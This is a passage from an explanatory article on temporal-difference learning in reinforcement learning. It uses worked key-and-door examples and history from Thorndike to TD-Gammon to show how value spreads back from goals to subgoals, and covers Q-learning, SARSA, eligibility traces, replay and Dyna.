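# How learned value spreads backward from goals to subgoals and plans: temporal-difference learning and dopamine

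## Delayed reward and the idea of a learned value

Temporal-difference learning is a method for learning from delayed rewards. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent (a program, a robot, an animal) can improve its behaviour by trial and error when its only guidance is a signal that marks outcomes as good or bad. The learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward lies ahead of each situation. This estimate is the situation's value, and the learner corrects it using the value of the situation that comes next. Over many repetitions, value spreads from the goal back to the steps that lead there. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carries a similar correcting signal.

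In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described what cats did when he shut them in boxes with food in view outside. One box opened only after the cat had pressed a platform, clawed at a string and pushed a bar. The cats scratched and bit at everything until the door opened. With practice they escaped faster, some cutting their time from 300 seconds to six or seven. Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of success stamps in the act that produced it. This can explain how the cats learned the last act in the series, but not how the press on the platform got any credit, since it came earlier, brought neither food nor an open door, and happened among dozens of useless scratches.

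### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning puts the problem in a standard form. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, which is whatever it can know about its circumstances that bears on what to do next, such as the position on a game board or a robot's location and battery charge. It takes an *action*, then enters a new state and receives a number called the *reward*, which is zero for most steps of the tasks relevant here. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state.

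What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of future rewards from a given moment, with later ones usually discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39% of its full value, and one a hundred steps away counts for almost nothing. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37%. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. It also favors reaching rewards sooner. Without it, an agent that earns 1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise has the same return whether it leaves at once or wanders for an hour first.

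*Value* is a learned estimate of expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from then on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. To choose an action using state values, an agent has to know which state each action would lead to. It doesn't need to know this if it has action values, because it can compare them directly. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter in a Stanford handbook on neural networks, gives the example of a robot collecting rubbish on a grid, with five possible actions (forward, back, left, right and pick up). The robot holds its present state fixed, computes a value for each action in turn, and uses those values to choose.

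### The Bellman equation

The return has a useful property. Everything after the first reward is itself a return, the one that starts a step later, so Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking averages on both sides gives the equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the approach in the 1950s:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r|s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s under the policy, and p(s′, r|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to next state s′ with reward r. The sums average the bracketed term over the possible actions and outcomes, so a state's value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

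Suppose a robot starts in a hallway, picks up a key, unlocks a door and rolls onto a charger. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the charger and nothing for the earlier steps. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. With the door open, the robot is one move from the reward, so that state has value 10. Picking up the key earns no reward, but holding it at the locked door has value 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it leads to the open door. Standing in the hallway has value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

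These figures depend on the policy. If the robot, once it holds the key, unlocks the door only half the time and otherwise drops the key and goes back to the hallway, the two equations become V(key) = ½ × 9 + ½ × 0.9 × V(hallway) and V(hallway) = 0.9 × V(key), which give about 7.6 for the key and 6.8 for the hallway. The reward at the charger is the same, but the key is worth less because the robot makes worse use of it. The loss comes from dropping the key, which has an action value of about 6.1, compared with 9 for unlocking the door. A robot that always took the better action would bring the values back to 9 for the key and 8.1 for the hallway.

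A second version of Bellman's equation applies to the best possible policy and replaces the average over actions with a maximum. An agent that knew the values that solve this version could act optimally in the long run by looking one step ahead and choosing the best action, because the values already account for later consequences.

Each state has one such equation, and for any fixed policy with γ below 1, the equations together have exactly one solution, which is the set of correct values. But the equations alone do not provide a way to learn these values, because an agent new to its surroundings does not know the probabilities p.

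### Means, ends and models

A *final* goal is something an agent seeks for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is something it seeks because it leads to something else. Reinforcement learning has a simple counterpart to this old distinction. The reward signal fixes what is final, and whatever else has value has it instrumentally. The charger is the robot's final goal. The key is a *subgoal*, an intermediate result worth seeking because of what it leads to, and its whole value of 9 comes from the charger. (To the robot's owner, of course, a charged battery is itself only a means. "Final" here is relative to the reward signal that somebody chose.)

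A single number can combine the two kinds of worth. If unlocking the door also earned a reward of 2, holding the key would be worth 2 + 9 = 11, and an agent that stored only the 11 would have no record of how much came from the door and how much from the charger. The missing record doesn't matter as long as nothing changes.

An agent can learn values with or without a *model*, which is anything that lets it predict the state and reward that will follow an action. An agent with a model can plan by working out what possible courses of action are worth before trying any of them. A model-free agent can't make these predictions. It looks up stored, or *cached*, values instead of recalculating them, and it can improve them only by acting and seeing what happens. *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes the return as a replacement for planning, since an agent with good values need only pick the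 next state with the highest value. This is true at the moment of choice, but the agent needs many trips through the task to learn those values, and they are good only for the world in which it learned them.

Animals do not seem to rely on cached values alone. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze that contained no food, and they showed little sign of learning. When he put food in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start. A learner that stored only reward values would have learned nothing before the food appeared, because every value would have been zero. The usual interpretation is that the rats had learned a model of the maze's layout and used it once there was food to find.

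### Three neighbouring ideas

*Back-chaining of value* is the spread of value from a goal to whatever reliably comes before it. Programmers, game theorists and animal trainers use similar terms for other things.

In logic programs, backward chaining is a way of searching for a proof. An early example is the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the 1950s. It started with the theorem it had to prove and looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that implied it in one step. If it found none, it listed propositions that would imply the theorem and tried to prove those in the same way. Such a program works backward by building a list of things still to prove. It needs no reward and does not assign estimates of future reward to the items on the list.

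Backward induction resembles temporal-difference learning much more closely. A game theorist marks the final positions of a game as won, lost or drawn, uses them to work out the value of every position one move earlier, and repeats this back to the opening. This moves value backward by Bellman's equation or something very like it. But it requires a complete model of the game and a sweep through the states in reverse order, and the full tree for chess has something like 10¹²⁰ branches. A model-free learner meets states in forward order and sees only those it visits.

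In what animal trainers call "backward chaining", the trainer teaches the last act of a routine first, because food follows it directly, then adds the act before it, and so on to the beginning. Temporal-difference learning does not require this order. The learner can run the whole routine from the start every time, and value will still spread back to the earlier acts. Backward chaining probably also works because value spreads backward, since by the time the trainer adds an earlier act, the chance to perform the later one is already worth something to the animal.

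### Chips, checkers and credit

Psychologists knew the phenomenon long before anyone applied Bellman's equation to learning. They call a once neutral stimulus a *conditioned reinforcer* when it can itself reinforce behaviour because it has predicted reward. In the classic demonstration, in 1936, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale's primate laboratories to use a slot machine that gave one grape for every poker chip. According to an account in Natural History's *Pick from the Past*, the chimpanzees had little interest in the chips at first, but would work to get them once they could exchange them for grapes. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's experiment and later ones as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it stands for, but thought it was still unclear whether chimpanzees could also barter with tokens.

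It is less certain how the chips gained their value. One of the six, a male called Moos, watched the experimenter put in a single chip, saw the grape roll out, then picked up another chip and did the same. That does not look like value spreading backward over many repetitions. Some writers took the experiment as a sign of higher mental processes, with the chip as a kind of symbol. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner disagreed. In *Cumulative Record*, he recalled conditioning a rat to behave in a similar way, to show that ordinary reinforcement could explain the performance. The rat is good evidence that a simple process can produce this sort of behaviour, but it does not show which process produced it in Moos.

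Clark Hull, another leading learning theorist of the period, gave conditioned reinforcement a larger role. Animals can learn even when reward comes well after the act, but Hull thought that an act's trace in the nervous system faded within 30 or 40 seconds at most. To explain learning over longer delays, he proposed in 1943 that conditioned reinforcement passes backward from the goal. Experiments gave this idea some support, showing that delay impairs learning less when the same stimuli regularly fill the interval and so can take on value.

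The idea developed separately in computing. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. At each move it compared the current position's score with the one it got by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference. It could therefore learn from every move without waiting for the end of the game. But a program that only brings its earlier scores into line with its later ones can eliminate the differences by giving every position the same score. To prevent this, Samuel kept the weight on piece advantage fixed, which tied the scores to something that usually goes with winning.

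Two years later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave this general difficulty its current name, the *credit-assignment problem*. A game involves a vast number of decisions but ends in a single result. Sharing the credit equally, a millionth to each of a million decisions, works only if the decisions hardly depend on one another. Minsky described a machine that generated random computer programs of 64 instructions and, after each success, favoured the individual instructions in the program. On some very simple problems it took about a thousand times as long as chance alone would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. State values avoid part of this problem. "Holding the key" has the same value however the robot got the key, so the learner does not have to judge every movement by the final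 result.

Minsky also sketched a machine that could reward itself along the way. One unit would learn which signals had often come before reward, and would then issue its own reward signals whenever they appeared. If it could also learn what predicted these new reward signals, the machine might manage whole chains of subproblems. He saw that this created a positive feedback loop in which the machine's values could drift away from anything useful, and he suggested that the same difficulty might explain why such chaining is so hard to demonstrate in lower animals. Bellman's equation partly solves this problem. Suppose two states lead only to each other, with no reward anywhere. Each must be worth γ times the other, so with γ below 1 both values must be zero, however high the initial estimates were.

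## How temporal-difference learning moves value back one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning uses experience in place of the unknown probabilities in Bellman's equation. The agent takes a step, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its value estimate for the state it just left part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, named this family of methods and gave the first convergence proofs for it, nearly thirty years after Samuel had used one in his checkers program.

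### The update and the error

The simplest version, TD(0), changes one value after every step:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Sₜ is the state the agent has just left, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward it received on leaving, and Sₜ₊₁ is the state where it arrived. The first two terms in the brackets form the *target*, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state. The last term is the old estimate. The target minus the old estimate is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, usually written δₜ. It is positive when things turn out better than the old estimate implied and negative when they turn out worse. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update. At 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the target. The state that ends a run has value 0 because no reward comes after it.

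The target contains an estimate, so the agent is correcting one guess with another. This is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose that every value in the table is within 1 of the correct one. The agent observes the reward and the next state, so on average only V(Sₜ₊₁) can introduce an error into the target, and the discount shrinks that error. If γ is 0.9, the average target is within 0.9 of the correct value. The worst error in the table therefore tends to fall as the agent keeps updating.

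### From the food back to the start

Suppose an agent goes from a start room into a corridor, picks up a key, opens a door and finds food worth a reward of 1, which ends the run. No other step earns a reward. The four states are the start room, the corridor, holding the key and standing at the open door. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, all values begin at 0, and the agent updates each state's value as it leaves that state.

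On the first run, the first three errors are all 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. At the last step the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the door's value rises to 0.5. The key's value stays at 0 because the agent updated it before the door's value rose. On the second run, the step from the key to the door has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the key's value to 0.225. The corridor's value first rises above 0 on the third run, and the start room's on the fourth.

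| After run | Start | Corridor | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The limits satisfy Bellman's equation, and each is 0.9 times the one to its right. Value moves back one state per run because each update gives a state part of the value that the next state had gained on earlier runs.

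Value spreads back slowly. The start room's value takes seven runs to reach half its limit, and with the same learning rate the first state in a chain of 100 would take 199 runs. Some of the delay comes from the order of the updates. If the agent saved the first run and updated its states in reverse order, from the door to the key, the corridor and the start, all four would have value after that one run. Sutton recommended working backward when learning from stored data, but an agent can't do this while the run is still in progress.

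### How the key comes to train the agent

On the third run, the agent steps from the corridor to the key and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 = 0.2025. This step brings no reward, so the error is positive only because the key has acquired a value and the corridor has not. In this theory, a subgoal inherits value in the sense that reaching it produces an error that can train earlier behaviour, just as food did on the first run.

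So far the error has changed only values. In an *actor-critic* method it also changes what the agent does. The critic learns state values by TD(0). The actor stores a preference for each action in each state and converts these preferences into probabilities, with an action's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its preference. After each step, the actor changes the preference for the action it took by

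βδₜ[1 − π(Aₜ|Sₜ)]

where β is the actor's own learning rate and π(Aₜ|Sₜ) is the probability that it gave the action. Preferences for the other actions move in the opposite direction, each in proportion to its own probability.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is equally likely to pick up the key or walk past it. With β at 1, the error of 0.2025 raises the preference for picking it up by about 0.1 and lowers the preference for walking past it by the same amount. The probability of picking up the key rises from 50% to about 55%, even though the food is still two steps away and the actor has no information about it.

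This error shrinks with more runs. Once the corridor is worth 0.81 and the key 0.9, reaching the key gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. The key keeps its value, but reaching it no longer causes learning because the corridor's value already predicts it. If the agent puts the key down and is back in the corridor without it, the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. This makes the actor less likely to put the key down again, even without any punishment.

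Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published an early actor-critic system in 1983 that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only outside feedback was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart ran off its track. The critic learned which positions usually came before a failure, so the actor could learn from a dangerous wobble long before the pole fell.

### Waiting for the outcome instead

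*Monte Carlo* learning does without bootstrapping. The agent waits until the run is over, adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed each state, and moves the state's value towards that return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

In the key example this is much faster. After one run the door is worth 0.5, the key 0.45, the corridor 0.405 and the start room 0.365, while TD(0) has changed only the door. The two kinds of error are closely related. If the values stay fixed during a run, the Monte Carlo error for a state equals the sum of all the TD errors from that state onward, each discounted by its distance:

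Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A Monte Carlo learner uses the whole sum to correct the state's value, while TD(0) uses only the first term. The later terms affect the state's value indirectly, on later runs, through the values of the states in between.

TD(0) can handle lucky outcomes better than a method that learns from final results. Sutton gives the example of a board position known from long experience to lose 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns from final results associates the new position with winning. TD(0) gives it a low value because it led to the bad position, which is more sensible, since the win depended on good luck after that point.

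A standard textbook example makes the difference exact. A learner has seen eight short episodes, with no discounting. One started in state A, moved to state B with no reward, and then ended with no reward. The other seven started in B and ended at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with no reward. The learner values B at 3/4, because six of its eight visits led to a reward of 1. There are two reasonable values for A. Monte Carlo learning gives it 0, because the learner has seen A once and the return was 0. TD(0), trained on the same eight episodes repeatedly until its values stop changing, gives A the value 3/4, because A led to B with no reward on the way.

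The Monte Carlo answer fits the data perfectly, since the only return seen from A was 0. The TD answer should predict new episodes better if the process has the *Markov property*, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. Then the seven other visits to B are evidence about A too, and a single return of 0 after A isn't unusual, because a quarter of visits to B end that way.

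If it doesn't hold, TD(0) can give very inaccurate values. Suppose that nine more episodes start in A, go to B and end without reward. B has now had 17 visits and six rewards, so TD(0) gives both states the value 6/17, or about 0.35. That is too high for A, since none of the ten episodes that started there earned a reward, and too low for episodes that start in B, six of seven of which did. Monte Carlo learning still correctly gives A the value 0. Sutton acknowledged the same weakness in his board-game example. If the bad position always led to a win when reached from the new position, temporal-difference methods could do no better than learning from final results, and might do worse.

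With repeated training on a fixed set of episodes, TD(0) arrives at the values that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. A learner could get the same values by building a model from those frequencies and solving Bellman's equation, but for *n* states it might need to store about *n*² transition probabilities. TD(0) uses this model implicitly, without building it, and needs to store only *n* values.

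Bootstrapping also lets the agent apply what it learned on one route to another. If someone adds a second entrance to the corridor after the corridor's value has reached 0.81, the new entrance gets a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.36, the first time the agent uses it. The agent makes this update as soon as it enters the corridor, before it has found the key or the food on that run. A Monte Carlo learner would have to wait for the run to end, and an unlucky run would give it a misleading first estimate.

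### Learning the values of actions

The actor-critic agent keeps its choices and its values separate. *SARSA* and *Q-learning* combine them by learning action values. Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced SARSA in 1994. It applies the TD update to a pair made up of a state and an action:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Its later name spells out what the update needs: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Chris Watkins had introduced Q-learning in 1989. It uses the best available action in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there:

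Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning it learns what actions are worth given how the agent really behaves, including its mistakes and experiments. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it learns what actions would be worth if the agent chose perfectly from then on. The earlier robot earned 10 at a charger but dropped the key half the time. If it keeps doing this, SARSA's value for picking up the key in the hallway will be about 6.8. Q-learning's value will be 8.1, because it is calculated as if the robot will go on to unlock the door.

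The choice between Q-learning and SARSA depends on whether the agent will eventually stop making mistakes. In a standard test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for falling off, which also sends it back to the start. It acts at random on 10% of its moves, to keep trying alternatives, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off when it makes a random move. SARSA's values include the points lost in those falls, so it settles on a longer path further from the edge and scores better during training. If the agent gradually stops making random moves, both methods end up with the shortest path.

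Taking the maximum in Q-learning can also make value estimates too high. When several actions are worth the same, some estimates will be too high by chance, and the maximum picks those. In one small test problem, the agent chooses between a safe move worth 0 and a move that loses 0.1 on average. The losing move leads to a state with many actions, each with an uncertain payoff, and early in training one of them usually looks profitable. Q-learning passes this overestimate back, and for a while the agent strongly prefers the losing move. A subgoal can therefore be valued more highly than its rewards justify. *Double Q-learning* largely removes the problem by keeping two sets of estimates from different experiences, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it.

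### Random walks and backgammon

Sutton tested the method on one of the simplest sequential problems. A marker starts in the middle of a row of seven squares and moves left or right at random until it reaches an end. The learner must estimate, for each of the five inner squares, the probability that the marker will finish on the right. The correct answers, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven versions of the method. They ranged from TD(0) to a conventional rule that corrected every prediction using the walk's final result, which for this problem amounts to Monte Carlo learning. The versions in between used eligibility traces, which let an error adjust predictions more than one step back.

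In the first experiment, each version went through its ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. TD(0) had the lowest average error and the conventional rule had the highest. This surprised people at the time, because the conventional rule was known to fit the training data as closely as possible. But the results of only ten walks depend heavily on chance, and the closest fit to them also fits the chance variation.

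In the second experiment, each version saw the walks only once. The conventional rule was still the worst, but the best was now an intermediate version closer to TD(0) than to the conventional rule. TD(0) did less well because it spreads changes slowly. If all the predictions start at 0.5 and the marker goes directly to the right-hand end, TD(0) changes only the prediction for the last square before the end, and a single pass through ten walks gives that change little chance to spread.

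The result shows that predictions can be better targets than actual outcomes, even when the predictions began as guesses. But the problem was tiny and suited the method, because the marker's position contains everything relevant to where it will finish. Nobody has proved that bootstrapping is faster in general.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, showed that the idea could work on a much bigger problem. A neural network estimated the chances of winning from a given position, and the program picked the move that led to the position with the best estimate. The rules determine the board position after each move, so state values were enough to choose a move. The network started with random settings and trained by playing against itself, adjusting each estimate towards the next one, with traces to speed up learning. The only reward came at the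 end of the game. After about 1.5 million games, a version that also looked a little way ahead lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying the program's choices.

Later versions also used board features that Tesauro had designed using knowledge of the game, so not all of their skill came from self-play. Backgammon is also unusually easy to start learning from scratch. The dice keep the pieces moving, and even two players who move at random will eventually finish, so TD-Gammon had a result to learn from in every game, starting with the first.

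### What the method needs

Sutton proved that for tasks that are certain to end, TD(0) predictions converge on average to the correct values if the learning rate is small enough. His proof covers a table with a separate entry for each state and some other simple ways of storing values. Later proofs showed that the values themselves, not just their averages, converge with probability 1 if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the learner can recover from any starting guess, but their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effects of chance die away. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state meets both requirements. With a constant rate, values keep fluctuating wherever outcomes are random.

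Q-learning converges to the best possible action values under similar conditions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. SARSA does too, if the agent also gradually stops choosing actions at random. These guarantees apply when the values are stored in a table, and they do not generally hold for neural networks like Tesauro's.

"Keeps trying every action" is a demanding condition when the only reward is at the end. *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains that when all values start at zero, the learner learns nothing useful until it first reaches the outcome. Suppose the agent in the key example has four actions to choose from in each state, and any wrong choice ends the run. Acting at random, it will reach the food about once in 256 runs. Until then, every TD error is zero, and the agent is no more likely to pick up the key on the 200th run than on the first. With ten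 states in the chain instead of four, it would succeed about once in a million runs.

A different reward, −1 for every step, can help. If all values start at 0, visited states soon have lower values than unvisited ones, which pushes the agent toward new places before it has ever found the goal. SARSA can learn to cross a windy grid this way. But the penalty gives the agent no information about where the goal is.

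The agent must also be able to tell that it has reached the subgoal. Suppose it records where it is but not what it is carrying. After it picks up the key, its recorded state is still just "in the corridor". Under Q-learning, the target for picking up the key is then 0.9 times the value of the best action in the corridor. This is always less than the value of going straight to the door, as long as the door has any value. The agent learns to leave the key where it is, finds the door locked, and the door's value falls toward zero too. Monte Carlo learning would at least give picking up the key a higher value, because the runs that include it more often end in food.

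Even a subgoal with its own entry can get the wrong value if the state leaves out something else that matters. Suppose there are now two doors, and the colour of a lamp in the start room shows which one has food behind it today. The agent can no longer see the lamp once it holds the key. If each door has the food half the time, the agent will learn a value of 0.5 for each door and 0.45 for the key, however many runs it makes. If the state includes the lamp's colour, the agent will learn a value of 1 for the right door and 0.9 for the key.

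Sutton assumed in his paper that each prediction depends only on the present observation, and pointed out that a designer can always satisfy this assumption by including earlier observations in the present one. For the lamp, this only doubles the number of states. But an agent that receives one of four possible observations at each step and remembers the last ten has over a million possible histories. A table needs a separate value for each history, and the agent has to visit each one to learn its value.

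## Faster routes: traces, multi-step returns and replay

TD(0) learns little from a single success because it moves value back only one state per run. An agent can learn faster by using more of the rewards that follow each state to update that state's value, by storing its runs and learning from them again, or by building a model and learning from simulated runs.

### Counting more real rewards

TD(0)'s target contains one real reward and then an estimate. An *n-step return* contains *n* real rewards before the estimate:

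Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

When *n* is 1, this is the TD(0) target, and when *n* is large enough to reach the end of the run, it is the Monte Carlo return. The agent has to wait *n* steps before it can update a state. In the key example, with the same learning rate of 0.5 and discount factor of 0.9, two-step returns move value back two states per run. After the first run, the door has a value of 0.5 and the key 0.45. On the second run, the start room gets its first value, about 0.182.

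It is hard to know in advance which *n* will work best, so TD(λ) (lambda, a number between 0 and 1) averages all of them:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)[Gₜ:ₜ₊₁ + λGₜ:ₜ₊₂ + λ²Gₜ:ₜ₊₃ + …]

Each return has λ times the weight of the one before, except the complete return, which gets the remaining weight. The start room is four steps from the food. With λ at 0.9, its one-step, two-step and three-step returns have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, which leaves 0.729 for the complete return. On the first run, the three shorter returns are zero and the complete return is 0.9³, or 0.729. The weighted average is 0.729 × 0.729, or about 0.531, and the start room's value rises halfway to it, to about 0.266.

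### Eligibility traces

This average seems to require waiting until the run is over. Sutton's 1988 paper showed how to avoid the wait. The agent keeps an *eligibility trace* e(s) for each state, a fading record of how recently it was there. At every step it shrinks all the traces, adds 1 to the trace of the state it is leaving, and then uses the latest TD error to correct every state in proportion to its trace:

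e(s) ← γλe(s) for every state, then e(Sₜ) ← e(Sₜ) + 1

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s) for every state

When the agent first finds the food, the error is 1. The door's trace is also 1, and each earlier state's trace is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times that of the state after it.

| State | Trace on first finding the food | Value after run 1 | Value after run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Key | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.63 |
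| Corridor | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Start | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.443 |

The start room's value is past half its limit after two runs, compared with seven for TD(0). This requires storing one extra number per state.

The trace depends on both γ and λ. In a table of values, γ determines the final values, while λ affects only how the agent learns them. The method is TD(0) when λ = 0 and Monte Carlo learning when λ = 1. The match with Monte Carlo is exact if the agent waits until the end of the run to apply its changes.

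Traces work for action values too, with one trace for each pair of state and action. In Q-learning, once the agent makes a random move, the rest of the run is no longer evidence about what the best actions would earn. Watkins therefore set all the traces to zero after such a move, so an agent that often experiments gets little benefit from them.

### What the longer reach costs

A longer return varies more because it includes the randomness of more steps. Suppose every step of the key example also added a random reward of 1 or −1. The variance of a one-step target would be 1, but the variance of the start room's complete return would be 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + 0.531, or about 3. However, the one-step target is wrong on average for as long as the next state's value is wrong.

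In *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning*, Anand and Precup (2021) ran a longer, 19-square version of Sutton's random walk and again found the lowest errors at intermediate values of λ. With λ close to 1, the errors were high even when the learning rate was low.

Traces also give credit to steps that did nothing useful. Suppose the agent stops to whistle in the corridor before it picks up the key. With traces on its action values, the first success gives picking up the key a value of 0.328 and whistling 0.266, because the trace records only that the whistle came one step earlier. Later runs correct this only partly. Whistling leaves the agent in the corridor, where it can still pick up the key, so its correct value is 0.9 times that of picking up the key at once. The agent learns to stop whistling because whistling wastes a step.

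Anand and Precup's own method, preferential TD, lets some states count for more than others. Each state has a preference β(s) between 0 and 1, which changes the trace rule to:

e(s) ← γ(1 − β(Sₜ))e(s) for every state, then e(Sₜ) ← e(Sₜ) + β(Sₜ)

The value of a state with a preference of 0 never changes, and earlier states don't use that value as a target. A state with a preference of 1 gets a full update and stops the trace from reaching further back. Suppose the start room and the key have preferences of 1 and the corridor and the door have 0. The first success gives the key a value of 0.45. On the second run, the start room gets 0.182 directly from the key, while the corridor stays at zero.

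This is useful when the agent can't trust its value estimates for some states. In one test, the agent chose between two corridors, one ending in a reward of 2 and the other in −1. The states inside the corridors looked like random noise, so the agent could not tell them apart. Anand and Precup set TD(λ) to bootstrap only from the clearly visible states, but its errors still grew with the length of the corridor, and more training eventually stopped helping. The learner computed values from weights shared between states, so each pointless correction to a noisy state also disturbed the values of the clear ones. Preferential TD did not update the noisy states and made much smaller errors. A variant of an older method, emphatic TD, learned slightly faster than preferential TD but had two settings to tune instead of one. On the largest of several grid tasks, preferential TD did best.

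In these tests of prediction, the agent followed a random policy throughout, and the researchers set the preferences by hand, knowing which states were clear. Preliminary experiments in *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning* suggest that credit also travels faster when the agent has a high preference for bottlenecks, such as a doorway that many routes pass through, though an agent in a new place would first have to find them.

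### Learning from the same run again

Traces fade, and the agent clears them at the end of each run. In *experience replay*, which Long-Ji Lin developed in the early 1990s, the agent stores each transition as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and later applies the ordinary update to it as if it were happening again.

Replaying a run backward spreads value to earlier states faster than replaying it forward. Suppose the agent stores the first run of the key example without updating anything, then replays it once from the end. The door's value rises to 0.5, the key's to 0.225, the corridor's to 0.101 and the start room's to 0.046. Without replay, the start room would take four real runs to reach that value. Four reverse replays of the same run bring the start room to half its limit. Each forward replay moves value back only one state, just as a new run would.

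A single reverse replay adds much less value to the start room than a trace does, because the learning rate halves the value at every link. But the agent can repeat the replay as often as it has time for. This is useful when steps in the world are slow or dangerous and the agent has computation to spare.

Replay adds no new evidence, however. If the agent has visited a position once and won by luck, a hundred replays will push the position's estimated value towards that of a certain win. Old transitions may also come from a policy the agent has since abandoned. Q-learning can still use them because it is off-policy, but an agent that replayed them with SARSA would learn action values for the old policy instead of its current one.

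### Practising in a model

A stored run also goes out of date when the world changes. If the food disappears, the memory still contains all the runs that ended in food. *Dyna*, which Sutton introduced in 1990, replaces the collection of old runs with a model that the agent keeps revising. After each real step, a simple Dyna agent does the following:

1. It updates the value of the action it just took, by Q-learning.
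2. It records in the model which reward and which next state followed.
3. It picks a state and action it has tried before, looks up the predicted result, and applies the same Q-learning update to that.
4. It repeats step 3 a fixed number of times before acting again.

In a small maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent that took no practice steps needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With five practice steps after each real one it needed about five runs, and with 50 it needed three. However, the quality of the practice depends on how accurate the model is. If a shortcut opens in a part of the maze the agent has stopped visiting, the model will not include it, and the agent may keep practising the longer route indefinitely.

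Picking the practice steps at random is also wasteful. After the first success in a chain of 100 states, only the last two steps would produce any error, so about 98 of every 100 random picks would change nothing. *Prioritized sweeping*, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993, keeps a queue of states ordered by how much an update would change their values. The agent updates the state at the front, uses the model to find every state that can lead there, and adds those that would now have large errors to the queue.

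In the key example, finding the food puts the door at the front of the queue with an error of 1. Because nothing in this world is random, the agent can correct the whole error instead of half of it, and the door's value becomes 1. The model lists the key as the state before the door, with an error of 0.9. Correcting the key's value gives the corridor an error of 0.81, and correcting the corridor's value gives the start room an error of 0.729. After a single run, four updates give all four states their correct values. Decreases in value spread in the same way, because the order of the queue depends on the size of each error, not its sign.

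### One reward, two steps back

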